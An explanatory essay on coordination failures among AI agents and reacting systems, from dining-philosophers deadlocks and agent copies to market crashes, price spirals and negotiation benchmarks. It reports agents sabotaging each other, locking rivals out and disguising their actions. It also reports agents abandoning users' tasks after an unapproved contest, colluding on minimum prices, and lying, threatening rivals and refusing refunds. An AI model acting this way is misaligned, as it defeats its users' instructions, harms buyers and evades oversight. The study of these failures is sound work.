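The first version of the study, from February 2026, covered only GPT-5.2, Claude and Grok, and presented the deadlocks as a weakness of language models that messages did not fix. For GPT-5.2, a single round of messages had raised the deadlock rate from 25% to 65%. The abstract also highlighted rates above 95% from tables of three, which the researchers later dropped because even random choice deadlocks there about 60% of the time. They now attribute the deadlocks to the set-up, in which identical agents had to commit at the same moment without first agreeing on anything.

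### Newer models, and what copies can know about each other

Newer models have replaced all the models in that study. Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026), in *Reward and Behavioral Measures of LLM Coordination in Dining Philosophers*, tested some of the successors in 30 runs each. Claude Opus 4.7 and Grok 4.2 deadlocked in 10% of runs, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 30% and GPT-5.4 in 53%. These rates are not comparable with the earlier ones because the copies took turns, each run lasted only five rounds, and eating required a separate move. They do show that taking turns does not always prevent deadlock.

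An open model, Mistral-Small 24B, deadlocked in 17% of runs but never ate a meal. It still scored 0.83, close to Claude's 0.87, because the scoring formula gave a full point for avoiding deadlock and comparatively little for meals. Such a score can reward a group for being safe even if it makes no progress.

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested other recent models in games that allowed one move and no messages. Each model knew it was playing against a copy of itself. In some games the copies did best by choosing the same action, and in others by choosing different ones. Several small open models did well when they had to match but came close to the worst possible result when they had to differ. GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemini 3.5 Flash did well at both. The copies played as Player 1 and Player 2, which may have helped them choose differently. The researchers did not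 test Luna or Flash in teams, where the open models did much worse.

Without some difference between the copies, even a perfect reasoner could not reliably choose differently from its copy. Yuan, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Theory of Scene*, prove this for two agents that have to pick different targets. If nothing distinguishes the agents, they choose with the same probabilities, so with eight targets they collide at least once in eight attempts on average. If they have to clear all eight targets in four steps, two at a time, their chance of never colliding is at most

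7/8 × 5/6 × 3/4 × 1/2 ≈ 0.27

The experiments, which used the open model Qwen3.5-35B, show when it helps to predict what a copy will do. Two copies of the model, labelled Leader and Follower, had ten steps to clear eight targets. They had to choose different targets in one test and the same target in the other. The table shows how often they cleared all eight.

| How the copies reasoned | Had to choose different targets | Had to choose the same target |
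|---|---|---|
| Each acted on what it saw | 40.7% | 96.7% |
| Each predicted the other and responded | 72.7% | 86.7% |
| Both used a shared rule and their roles | 99.3% | 100% |

Prediction helped the copies separate but made it harder for them to meet, because they sometimes guessed differently when several targets were equally obvious. The labels alone did not help much, since "Leader" does not specify which targets are the leader's. The shared rule required each copy to work out whether the targets needed one agent or both, divide the work accordingly, and take the part for its role.

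### Copies in open-ended work

Copies also behave alike when they have far more than four possible actions. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes experiments with the company's Claude models. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 created a branch (a separate line of work in the shared code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In a writing workshop with no set subject, several agents in different runs gave their first story the same title.

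Using different models only partly reduces the similarity. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) reports that answers from different language models agreed substantially more often than people's answers, which agreed 14% of the time.

Similar choices are a particular problem when capacity is limited. Anthropic asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited bandwidth. When the agents had no other way to coordinate, they set up programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs, about one for every 20,500 requests. Asking more often is an agent's best response if the others keep asking at their present rate, but when every agent does it, the extra requests clog the system. Anthropic does not report how many jobs a well-coordinated group would have completed, so the number lost to the extra requests is unknown.

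*HiveMind* (2026) suggests borrowing solutions from operating systems and the internet. A gatekeeper can limit how many agents use a service at once, whether or not the agents cooperate. Alternatively, each agent can raise its request rate slowly and cut it sharply at the first sign of congestion, as internet connections do. The second approach makes the reciprocal assumption that other agents will also slow down. An agent that never does can take the capacity that the others give up.

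Agents can also avoid conflicts by working on separate files. Anthropic had groups of up to 80 agents spend 12 hours building a game. In the largest groups, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 agents submitted 876 and 980 changes to the shared code, respectively, but most were never merged, often because they conflicted with one another. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview agents got most of their changes merged, mainly by keeping to their own files. Only Sonnet 5 agents both worked on shared files and got most of their changes merged. Assigning roles in advance, or making one agent the chief executive, made little difference.

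### Three agents with incompatible tasks

In another experiment, Anthropic told three copies of the same model to rewrite one Python program on a shared server, each in a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. The copies had four hours, and Anthropic ran 120 episodes for each model it tested.

Each agent's task made sense only if nobody else was changing the program. When the others interfered, agents of every model tested soon assumed the interference was deliberate. They began to sabotage each other's work, lock each other out and disguise what they were doing.

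Some conflicts ended when one agent shut the others out by force, some when all but one gave up, and others when the agents agreed on a truce. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most runs ended by force or never settled, and dozens were unresolved when time ran out. Most runs with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. In some Mythos runs, one agent won by force before the agents reversed this and agreed on a truce.

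In many of the successful runs, the agents recognised that they had conflicting instructions, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. In several Mythos 5 runs, they instead settled the conflict with a performance contest between the languages, though no user had agreed to this. The losing agents abandoned the tasks their users had given them. One agent looked for measures that would seem neutral but favour its own language.

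Anthropic suspects that success depends partly on whether a model predicts how others will react, and partly on whether it stops and defers to a human when it should. This fits the poor results of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, which repeatedly failed to consider the other agents' goals. But the models differ in many other ways, and the experiment did not vary foresight alone. The dining-philosophers study came closer to isolating foresight because it changed only the instructions, although its advice included the hint about waiting.

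Foresight can also make a conflict worse, because an agent that expects others to lock it out may lock them out first. Yuan and colleagues saw a milder version of this in a game where five agents harvested a shared resource. Agents that expected the others to harvest had a reason to take more before the resource ran out. Groups whose members predicted each other's harvests lasted for 32% of the game on average, compared with 26% for groups that made no predictions and 85% for groups using the shared rule.

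Anthropic concludes that greater intelligence does not naturally lead to coordination. Its Mythos models were among the most capable it tested, and they often locked out other agents before agreeing to a truce. But Mythos 5 reached a truce in nearly every run. The results show that a capable model may still start by using force, but they don't rule out that better training can make models both more capable and more cooperative.

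### What carries over from robots

Symmetry and simultaneous decisions cause coordination failures in both settings. Five dining philosophers can all take the right fork at once, just as two robots can both turn to avoid each other and then both straighten up.

Shared rules also work in both settings, but they depend on the other agents following them. The ordering rule for forks requires the other philosophers to put their forks down after eating, just as ORCA requires the other robot to do its half of the avoiding. If an agent from another company keeps hold of a fork, its neighbours can starve even if they follow the rule.

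Most of the mathematics of robot safety does not apply to language-model agents. It relies on the distance between robots and on limits to how fast they can move, but two edits to a program have no such distance between them. Renaming one function can break a file elsewhere in the project, and the number of changed lines does not show how much damage an edit can do. A designer therefore has no obvious margin for a safety filter to protect and no speed limit from which to calculate a worst case.

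Robots can also usually detect each other directly, whereas a language-model agent may see only that a file has changed, without knowing who changed it or why. The three agents in the migration experiment did not know at first that the others existed, so they could not have followed a rule about giving way.

Software has some advantages over physical space, however. An operator can give each agent its own copy of the code, which is impossible with a corridor that robots share. A system can also undo many bad edits and make every agent go through the same gatekeeper. Agents can explain their instructions to each other in ordinary language, which is how many of the truces began.

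### From one safe agent to a safe group

A developer who tests an agent alone in a workspace learns how it behaves when nothing else changes. Both agents in the canary case could pass such a test every time and still leave the bad version running when they worked together.

Actions that are harmless individually can also cause harm together. Suppose a server can handle 100 requests a second. Three agents that each send 30 requests a second stay under that limit, but a fourth agent sending requests at the same rate overloads the server.

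Tests of one agent also do not show whether copies will fail together. Suppose that each of 30 agents has a 1% chance of making a serious mistake in a given situation. If their mistakes are independent, there is a 26% chance that at least one agent makes it, but almost no chance that five do. If the agents always behave identically, there is only a 1% chance of any mistake, but all 30 make it at once, and an operator who could replace one faulty agent may be unable to cope with 30.

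A group of agents can do worse than a single agent. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options, such as candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, but each agent also knew something the others did not. A single agent with all the facts chose correctly almost every time. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time.

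Some individual guarantees, such as promises never to do something, can extend to a group, as in Abadi and Lamport's example. If every agent promises not to delete the customer database, the group will not delete it either. The promise needed in the two-agent coding example is much harder to keep. B would have to promise never to rename a function that another agent is about to use, but B cannot see that A plans to use the function until A saves its file.

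This is a reason to put some of the safeguards in the workspace. A gatekeeper that tests the combined code before accepting a change would catch the missing function, whichever agent caused it. It would still miss any fault its tests do not cover, and it cannot ensure that the agents submit changes that pass.

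## Agents that trade and bargain

Agents that share no physical space or files can still affect each other through prices. A large sale lowers the price for everyone, including the seller. A guarantee that treats the price as beyond the agent's influence therefore assumes that no other trader will react to what the agent does.

In the 1980s, American pension funds bought a guarantee of this kind called portfolio insurance. It was meant to let a fund profit when share prices rose while limiting its loss when they fell. No insurer backed it. A computer model calculated how much of the fund to hold in shares and how much in cash at each level of the market. The fund sold shares as prices fell, so that it would have few left by the time its loss reached the limit, and bought them back as prices rose. A put option, a contract that lets its owner sell at a fixed price, gives similar protection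 for a fee. *Investigating the 1987 Stock Market Crash*, from stories.finance, explains that imitating the option by trading was supposed to cost less than buying one.

The calculation assumed that the fund could sell at roughly the current price, which is reasonable for one small fund. But by October 1987, funds were using the strategy to protect $60 billion to $90 billion of shares, according to the Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988), which investigated that month's crash. A fund following a typical model would sell more than 20% of its shares after the market fell 10%.

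At that rate, $60 billion of insured shares lead to $1.2 billion of sales for every 1% fall. If each $1 billion of sales lowers prices by 0.5%, an initial fall of 10% triggers $12 billion of sales, which lower prices by another 6%. That triggers more sales and a further fall of 3.6%, and so on, until prices are down 25%. The feedback gain is 0.6, meaning that each fall causes another 0.6 times as large. If each $1 billion of sales lowered prices by 0.9%, the gain would be above 1 and prices would keep falling until something outside this calculation intervened.

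For a single fund with $100 million of shares, the gain in the first example is only 0.001. Its managers could test the strategy on years of past prices without finding anything wrong, because few other funds used it then.

### The crash of October 1987

Disappointing trade figures and a proposal to end tax benefits for company takeovers started a fall of about 10% in share prices between Wednesday 14 and Friday 16 October. Under the models, the insured funds should have sold at least $12 billion by Friday evening, but they had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one fund's adviser told it to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could work out that these sales were coming, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

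On Monday the Dow Jones index fell by 22.6%, its largest one-day fall. Portfolio insurers sold about $4 billion of index futures, contracts whose value follows a share index. Three of them also sold almost $2 billion of shares directly. Arbitrage traders bought the cheap futures in Chicago and sold shares in New York, which spread the fall from one market to the other. Even so, the insurers made only a fraction of the sales their models required, and many funds still held shares that the guarantee assumed they had already sold.

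The task force blamed an "illusion of liquidity". There had seemed to be plenty of buyers as long as only a few funds wanted to sell at once. The guarantee had also encouraged funds to hold more shares, because their managers believed they could sell quickly, and this had helped push prices up before the crash.

Experts disagreed about how much of the crash the strategy caused. Baigent and Massaro (2005), in *Derivatives and the 1987 market crash*, call the strategy the only plausible explanation for the sequence and size of the events. The Securities and Exchange Commission said that trading strategies using futures were a significant factor but not the only cause. The CFTC (1988), which regulates American futures markets, doubted that a downward spiral had occurred. It argued that the interaction between futures and shares produced at most a brief realignment of prices, which was a result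 of the general fall, not its cause.

The two sides' estimates of how much the insurers sold are closer than they first appear. The task force put the insurers' share of Monday's futures sales at over 40%, while the CFTC's data give 12% to 24%, according to *Stock Index Futures and Stock Market Activity in October 1987*. But the task force left out trades by the futures market's own dealers. With those trades included, its figures give 34,500 contracts out of 162,000, or 21%. The two sides mainly disagree about how far those sales lowered prices.

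Shiller (1988), in *Portfolio Insurance and Other Investor Fashions*, offers a different explanation. Investors had always sold shares to cut their losses, with or without a computer model. In a survey just after the crash, 10.2% of institutional investors said they had some such policy, but only 5.5% used portfolio insurance. About half of the institutions said they had been thinking or talking about the crash of 1929 in the days beforehand. Shiller suggests that many investors took the first falls as the start of another crash and sold. In this explanation, falling prices still cause sales and sales still cause prices to fall, but ordinary investors contribute to the loop as well as the models.

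Tuesday's events support the view that the insurers contributed to the crash. At 12:15 p.m. the Chicago exchange suspended futures trading, which cut most of them off from the market, and the Dow rose 125 points in about 45 minutes. When trading resumed, the insurers started selling again and the Dow lost almost 100 points in half an hour. But the suspension also removed alarming prices from traders' screens and left buyers with no cheap alternative to shares, so the insurers' absence may not explain the whole rise. The insurers probably made the crash faster and deeper, but nobody has shown how far prices would have fallen without them.

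### Two firms settle, four do not

In an older economic model, we can calculate exactly when a group of reacting agents will settle. Several firms sell the same product, and the price falls as their total output rises. In each round, every firm chooses its best response, which is the most profitable quantity if the others repeat their last output. Theocharis published the result in 1960, although Puu (2006) points out in *Rational Expectations and the Cournot-Theocharis Problem* that the Swedish economist Palander had found it about twenty years earlier.

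Let the price be a − bQ, where Q is total output, and let each unit cost c to make. If the other firms together produce R, a firm that produces q earns

(a − b(R + q) − c) × q

This profit is highest when

q = (a − c) / 2b − R/2

So a firm makes half a unit less for every extra unit that the others made in the last round. Adding up this equation for all n firms counts each firm's old output n − 1 times, once for every other firm that responds to it. The total therefore follows the rule

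new Q = n(a − c) / 2b − (n − 1)/2 × old Q

With n firms, the feedback gain is (n − 1)/2. The feedback is negative, so too much output in one round leads to too little in the next. With two firms the gain is 1/2, so each error is half the size of the one before. With three it is 1, and the errors stay the same size. With four it is 1.5, and they grow. The same condition, a gain below 1, determined whether the recalibrated safety radius around a pedestrian would settle.

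The table uses numbers from *Stability of the Cournot Process* (Huck, Normann and Oechssler, 2002). The price is 100 minus total output, or zero if total output is above 100, and each unit costs 1 to make. Every firm starts by making 20 units. In equilibrium, no firm could earn more by changing only its own output.

| Round | Output per firm, two firms | Output per firm, three firms | Output per firm, four firms |
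|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 39.5 | 29.5 | 19.5 |
| 3 | 29.8 | 20 | 20.3 |
| 4 | 34.6 | 29.5 | 19.1 |
| 5 | 32.2 | 20 | 20.8 |
| 12 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 2.5 |
| 13 | 33.0 | 20 | 45.7 |
| 14 | 33.0 | 29.5 | 0 |
| 15 | 33.0 | 20 | 49.5 |
| Equilibrium | 33 | 24.75 | 19.8 |

The four firms start closest to their equilibrium, only 0.2 units away, but end up furthest from it. By round 13 they produce so much that the price falls to zero. All four then stop producing. Each sees that the others are making nothing and makes 49.5 units, the best quantity for a firm with no competitors, so the price falls to zero again. They keep alternating between making nothing and making 49.5 units each.

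Noticing the pattern does not help the firms, because their responses change it. Puu shows that if they learn that output repeats every two rounds, and each starts to respond to what the others did two rounds ago, the cycle becomes four rounds long. If they learn that cycle too, it becomes eight. The only pattern they can all predict correctly and act on is one in which every firm's output stays constant.

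Whether firms settle depends on their costs and on how similar their products are. Firms with much higher costs may drop out and leave one or two that settle. In *On the Oscillations in Cournot Games with Best Response Strategies*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024) prove that firms with different costs end up either in equilibrium or in a two-round oscillation. Firms also settle more easily if their products are not perfect substitutes. In *Theocharis Problem Reconsidered in Differentiated Oligopoly*, Matsumoto and Szidarovszky (2014) multiply the gain by a number γ, which is 1 for identical products and 0 for unrelated ones. Four firms then settle if γ is below 2/3.

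### Moving only part of the way

Firms that sell identical products can still settle if they respond less sharply. Suppose that in each round every firm moves only a fraction μ of the way from its last output to its best response. It keeps 1 − μ of the old error and adds μ times the error that a full response would have produced. Each round therefore multiplies the error in total output by

(1 − μ) − μ(n − 1)/2 = 1 − μ(n + 1)/2

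The error shrinks if this number is between −1 and 1, which requires μ to be less than 4/(n + 1). *A linear oligopoly model with adaptive expectations* gives the same limit for firms that gradually adjust their expectations instead of their output. With four firms, each must therefore move less than 80% of the way. If they move halfway, their outputs go from 20 to 19.75 and then 19.81, and soon settle at 19.8.

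A designer who chooses μ has to know how many firms there will be. If each firm moves halfway (μ = 1/2), the market settles with up to six firms. With seven it oscillates forever, and with eight the oscillations grow, even though none of the original firms has changed its rule.

Whether partial adjustment works also depends on the rules the other agents use. *Price and Quantity Competition in Dynamic Oligopolies with Product Differentiation* (Matsumoto and Szidarovszky, 2018) gives a stability condition for firms that adjust at different speeds. Applied to four firms with identical products, the condition implies that the group settles if two firms jump all the way to their best response and the other two move only halfway. If three jump, the group does not settle, however slowly the fourth moves. One careful agent therefore cannot make partial adjustment work alone, just as one robot's half-turn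 is not enough unless the other robot also makes one.

People seem to adjust partially without being told to. Huck and colleagues had 48 participants play the four-firm game in groups of four for 40 rounds. In half of the groups, everyone could change output every round, and the theory predicts wild swings. In the other half, each participant had a one-in-three chance each round of having to repeat their last quantity, which should make the group settle. Both kinds of group stayed near the equilibrium total of 79.2, averaging 82.8 and 84.3.

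The participants had a calculator that showed them the best response, and they used it in two rounds out of three, but only about 5% of their moves went exactly to the best response. Many moves went part of the way, and participants also tended to copy the average output of the others. A computer program that follows its rule exactly does neither unless a designer adds these behaviors.

### The $23 million book about flies

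In 2011, for example, two booksellers on Amazon used programs that followed such rules exactly. Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how a member of his biology laboratory tried to buy *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print textbook. Used copies started at $35.54, but the cheaper of two new copies cost $1,730,045.91.

Eisen watched the two prices for several days and worked out the rules behind them. Once a day, the seller profnath set its price at 0.9983 times that of the seller bordeebook. A few hours later, bordeebook set its price at 1.270589 times profnath's new price. Multiplying the two multipliers gives about 1.268, so both prices rose by about 27% a day.

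Each seller's pricing rule made sense if the other's price did not change. Profnath apparently wanted to be slightly cheaper than its competitor. Eisen guesses that bordeebook did not have the book and planned to buy profnath's copy if a customer ordered one. It would therefore have to charge more than profnath to cover its cost, and would rely on its better customer ratings to attract buyers.

The higher price peaked at $23,698,655.93 on 18 April. The next day, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, and bordeebook's then fell to $134.97. Starting from $134.97, the two rules would take about 51 rounds, or roughly seven weeks, to reach the peak.

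The prices did not oscillate because each seller responded to a higher price by raising its own, so the errors accumulated in one direction. If bordeebook had asked for only 0.1% more than profnath, the product of the two sellers' multipliers would have been just below 1, and both prices would have slowly fallen. A maximum price in either program would also have stopped the climb, whatever the other program did.

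### When reactions keep prices high

The $23 million price for the book was an obvious mistake, and nobody paid it. Agents reacting to each other's prices can also keep them steady at a level that harms buyers, which is harder to notice.

Suppose four sellers each pay 10 for a product and sell it at 14. In each round, 100 buyers choose the lowest price and divide evenly among sellers who tie, so each seller gets 25 buyers and earns 100. A seller that expects the others to keep their prices should cut its own to 13, because it would then get all 100 buyers and earn 300. If every seller reasons like this, they keep undercutting each other until the price is close to 10.

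But if the others match the cut at once, the seller that made it still has only 25 buyers and now earns 75. A seller that foresees this has no reason to cut its price. Competition protects buyers here because each seller expects to gain customers before the others react. The passive assumption therefore benefits the public, and buyers are worse off when sellers predict each other's reactions better.

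In experiments published in August 2026, Anthropic put three to eight language-model agents in a pricing game of this kind. All paid the same wholesale price, and each agent's goal was to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost immediately, and by the third round they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny by reading a public board of listings.

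Anthropic does not report how far the prices were above cost, so the harm to buyers is unknown. Matching prices alone are weak evidence of collusion, because sellers who compete hard on the same product would also end up charging the same price. The agreements on minimum prices are much stronger evidence.

Much simpler programs can also keep prices high. The economists Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues reported in 2020 that, in simulations, pricing programs that learned by trial and error settled on prices above the competitive level without exchanging messages. When one program cut its price, the other cut its price too, and then both gradually returned to the higher price.

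Whether language models collude seems to depend partly on their training. *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (Anderson, 2026) discusses Vending Bench Arena, a simulation in which agents run competing businesses. Claude models lied, formed illegal cartels, threatened rivals and refused to pay refunds. Anthropic attributed this to training on business tasks and to training meant to help the models resist hostile agents. When Anthropic left that training out for Opus 4.8, the behaviour disappeared. Training agents to resist exploitation may therefore lead them to exploit others.

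A ban on secret agreements would not have prevented the price matching, because the agents used only public information. Every agent could have obeyed the ban, and buyers would still have paid too much.

### Limits and promises in a negotiation

A buyer who sends an agent to negotiate might tell it never to pay more than $100. This is a safety property, and the agent can satisfy it whatever the seller does, because it can always refuse to buy. The buyer might also want the agent to save at least $15, or to come back with a deal. These are progress properties, and whether the agent can satisfy them depends on the seller. If the agent buys nothing, it stays within its limit but achieves neither of the other goals.

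Turning a hoped-for gain into a strict limit can prevent a deal that both sides want. Suppose a buyer would pay up to $100 and a seller would accept as little as $80. Any price in between benefits them both. But if the buyer's agent must save at least $15, it cannot go above $85, and if the seller's agent must make at least $10 more than the seller's minimum, it cannot go below $90. The agents then cannot agree on a price, even though both follow their instructions.

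John Nash studied this conflict in its simplest form in 1953. In his demand game, two players each claim part of a sum of money without knowing the other's claim. If the claims add up to no more than the sum, each player gets what they claimed. Otherwise both get nothing. In the example, the sum is the $20 between the two limits. The buyer claims $15 and the seller claims $10, which adds up to $25, so both get nothing.

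The best response to a claim is to claim everything that is left. Suppose both players claim $12 and get nothing. If each expects the other to claim $12 again, both claim $8, which leaves $4 unclaimed. If each then expects the other to claim $8 again, both go back to $12. Each extra dollar in one player's claim lowers the other's next claim by a dollar, so the feedback gain is 1, as with three firms, and the players can alternate forever between no deal and a wasteful one.

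Any two claims that add up to $20 are stable, since neither player can gain by changing theirs alone. The players therefore have many possible agreements and no way to choose between them. Nash resolved this by supposing that the players are slightly unsure how much there is to share, which favours the split whose shares have the largest product. Here that is $10 each, since 10 × 10 is more than, for example, 12 × 8.

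Two copies of an agent have an advantage in this game. If they know they will make the same claim, neither can safely ask for more than $10. But this works only if both know that the total is $20. In an ordinary negotiation, the buyer does not know that the seller would accept $80, and the seller has a reason to name a higher figure.

### Language models as negotiators

Recent language models usually reach a deal if the other side is willing. *E-Commerce Bench* (2026) had 18 models run a simulated business for a year and buy stock from suppliers. Of 12,060 completed negotiations with honest suppliers, 73 ended without a deal, and in 72 of those the model turned the offer down. However, this count leaves out negotiations that a model opened and never returned to, which were 10.9% of the total. Counting those as failures raises the failure rate from below 1% to above 10%.

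The models differed more in the prices they got. Claude Opus 4.7 kept 81% of the bargaining range for itself, while Kimi K2.6 kept 60%. No model pushed suppliers all the way down to their costs. The choice of model made about four times as much difference as the type of supplier. But each supplier followed one of six set patterns, so the test gives little evidence of what happens when both sides adapt to each other.

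*The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) put language models on both sides of a negotiation. Negotiations that stalled usually did so because the buyer kept asking for a lower price after the seller had stated its minimum. Weaker models with small budgets did this most, especially Qwen2.5-7B. Persisting can be reasonable, since the seller may be bluffing, but if the stated minimum is real, the buyer loses a deal it could have afforded.

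Buyers with large budgets tended to overpay while staying within the limit. When the budget was at or above the retail price, they often accepted the first offer that fell within it. A user who raises the limit from $100 to $150, just to be safe, may pay more for the same item. One remedy would be to hide the full budget from the negotiating model and enforce it elsewhere.

Another reason to enforce limits outside the model is that a model may accept a bad deal even when instructed not to. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) compares language models negotiating supply contracts with the calculated behavior of perfectly rational negotiators, who would agree within two rounds whenever a deal could benefit both sides. More capable models captured more of the possible gains and more reliably avoided contracts that left their own side worse off than no deal. A payment system that rejects anything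 above $100 comes much closer to guaranteeing a limit than an instruction does, because nothing the seller says can change the limit.

The number of deals is a poor measure of how well a negotiation went. In *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (2026), allowing buyers to use deception raised the share of negotiations that ended in a deal by 10.62 percentage points and improved the buyers' scores. A seller who looked only at the number of sales might think the negotiations were going better. Buyers did worse with every model when the seller had a monopoly.

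In the same experiments, most models reached deals more often with opponents from their own series. GPT-4o did so in four of the five markets. Related models may use similar standards for a reasonable offer, which would act like a shared convention. If so, a company that tests its negotiating agent against a copy of that agent will overestimate how often it reaches deals with other companies' agents.

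### A marketplace full of agents

Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) note in *Magentic Marketplace* that existing agents for shopping or customer service implicitly assume there is no agent on the other side. The researchers built a simulated market where assistant agents act for customers and service agents act for businesses such as Mexican restaurants and building contractors. A customer might want a restaurant that serves empanadas and has free parking. The assistant searches for businesses, exchanges messages with them, receives proposals and pays for one. At the start, it does not know which businesses can meet the request or what they charge, and the businesses do not know the customer's budget.

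The best models came close to the best possible result for customers only when search worked ideally. Their performance fell sharply as the market grew. All the models also strongly favoured the first proposal they received, which made a fast response 10 to 30 times as valuable to a business as a better offer.

An assistant that takes the first acceptable proposal saves time and would do little harm if businesses didn't react. But businesses that notice have a reason to spend money on answering faster instead of on better food or lower prices. Once they all answer equally fast, none has an advantage and customers have worse options than before. The agents that flooded Anthropic's job queue with 30 requests a second were competing on speed in a similar way.

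A marketplace operator could end the race, without any cooperation from the businesses, by holding all proposals until a deadline and showing them in random order. But this would not make the assistants compare the proposals properly, so unless they improved, the sale would depend on luck instead of speed.
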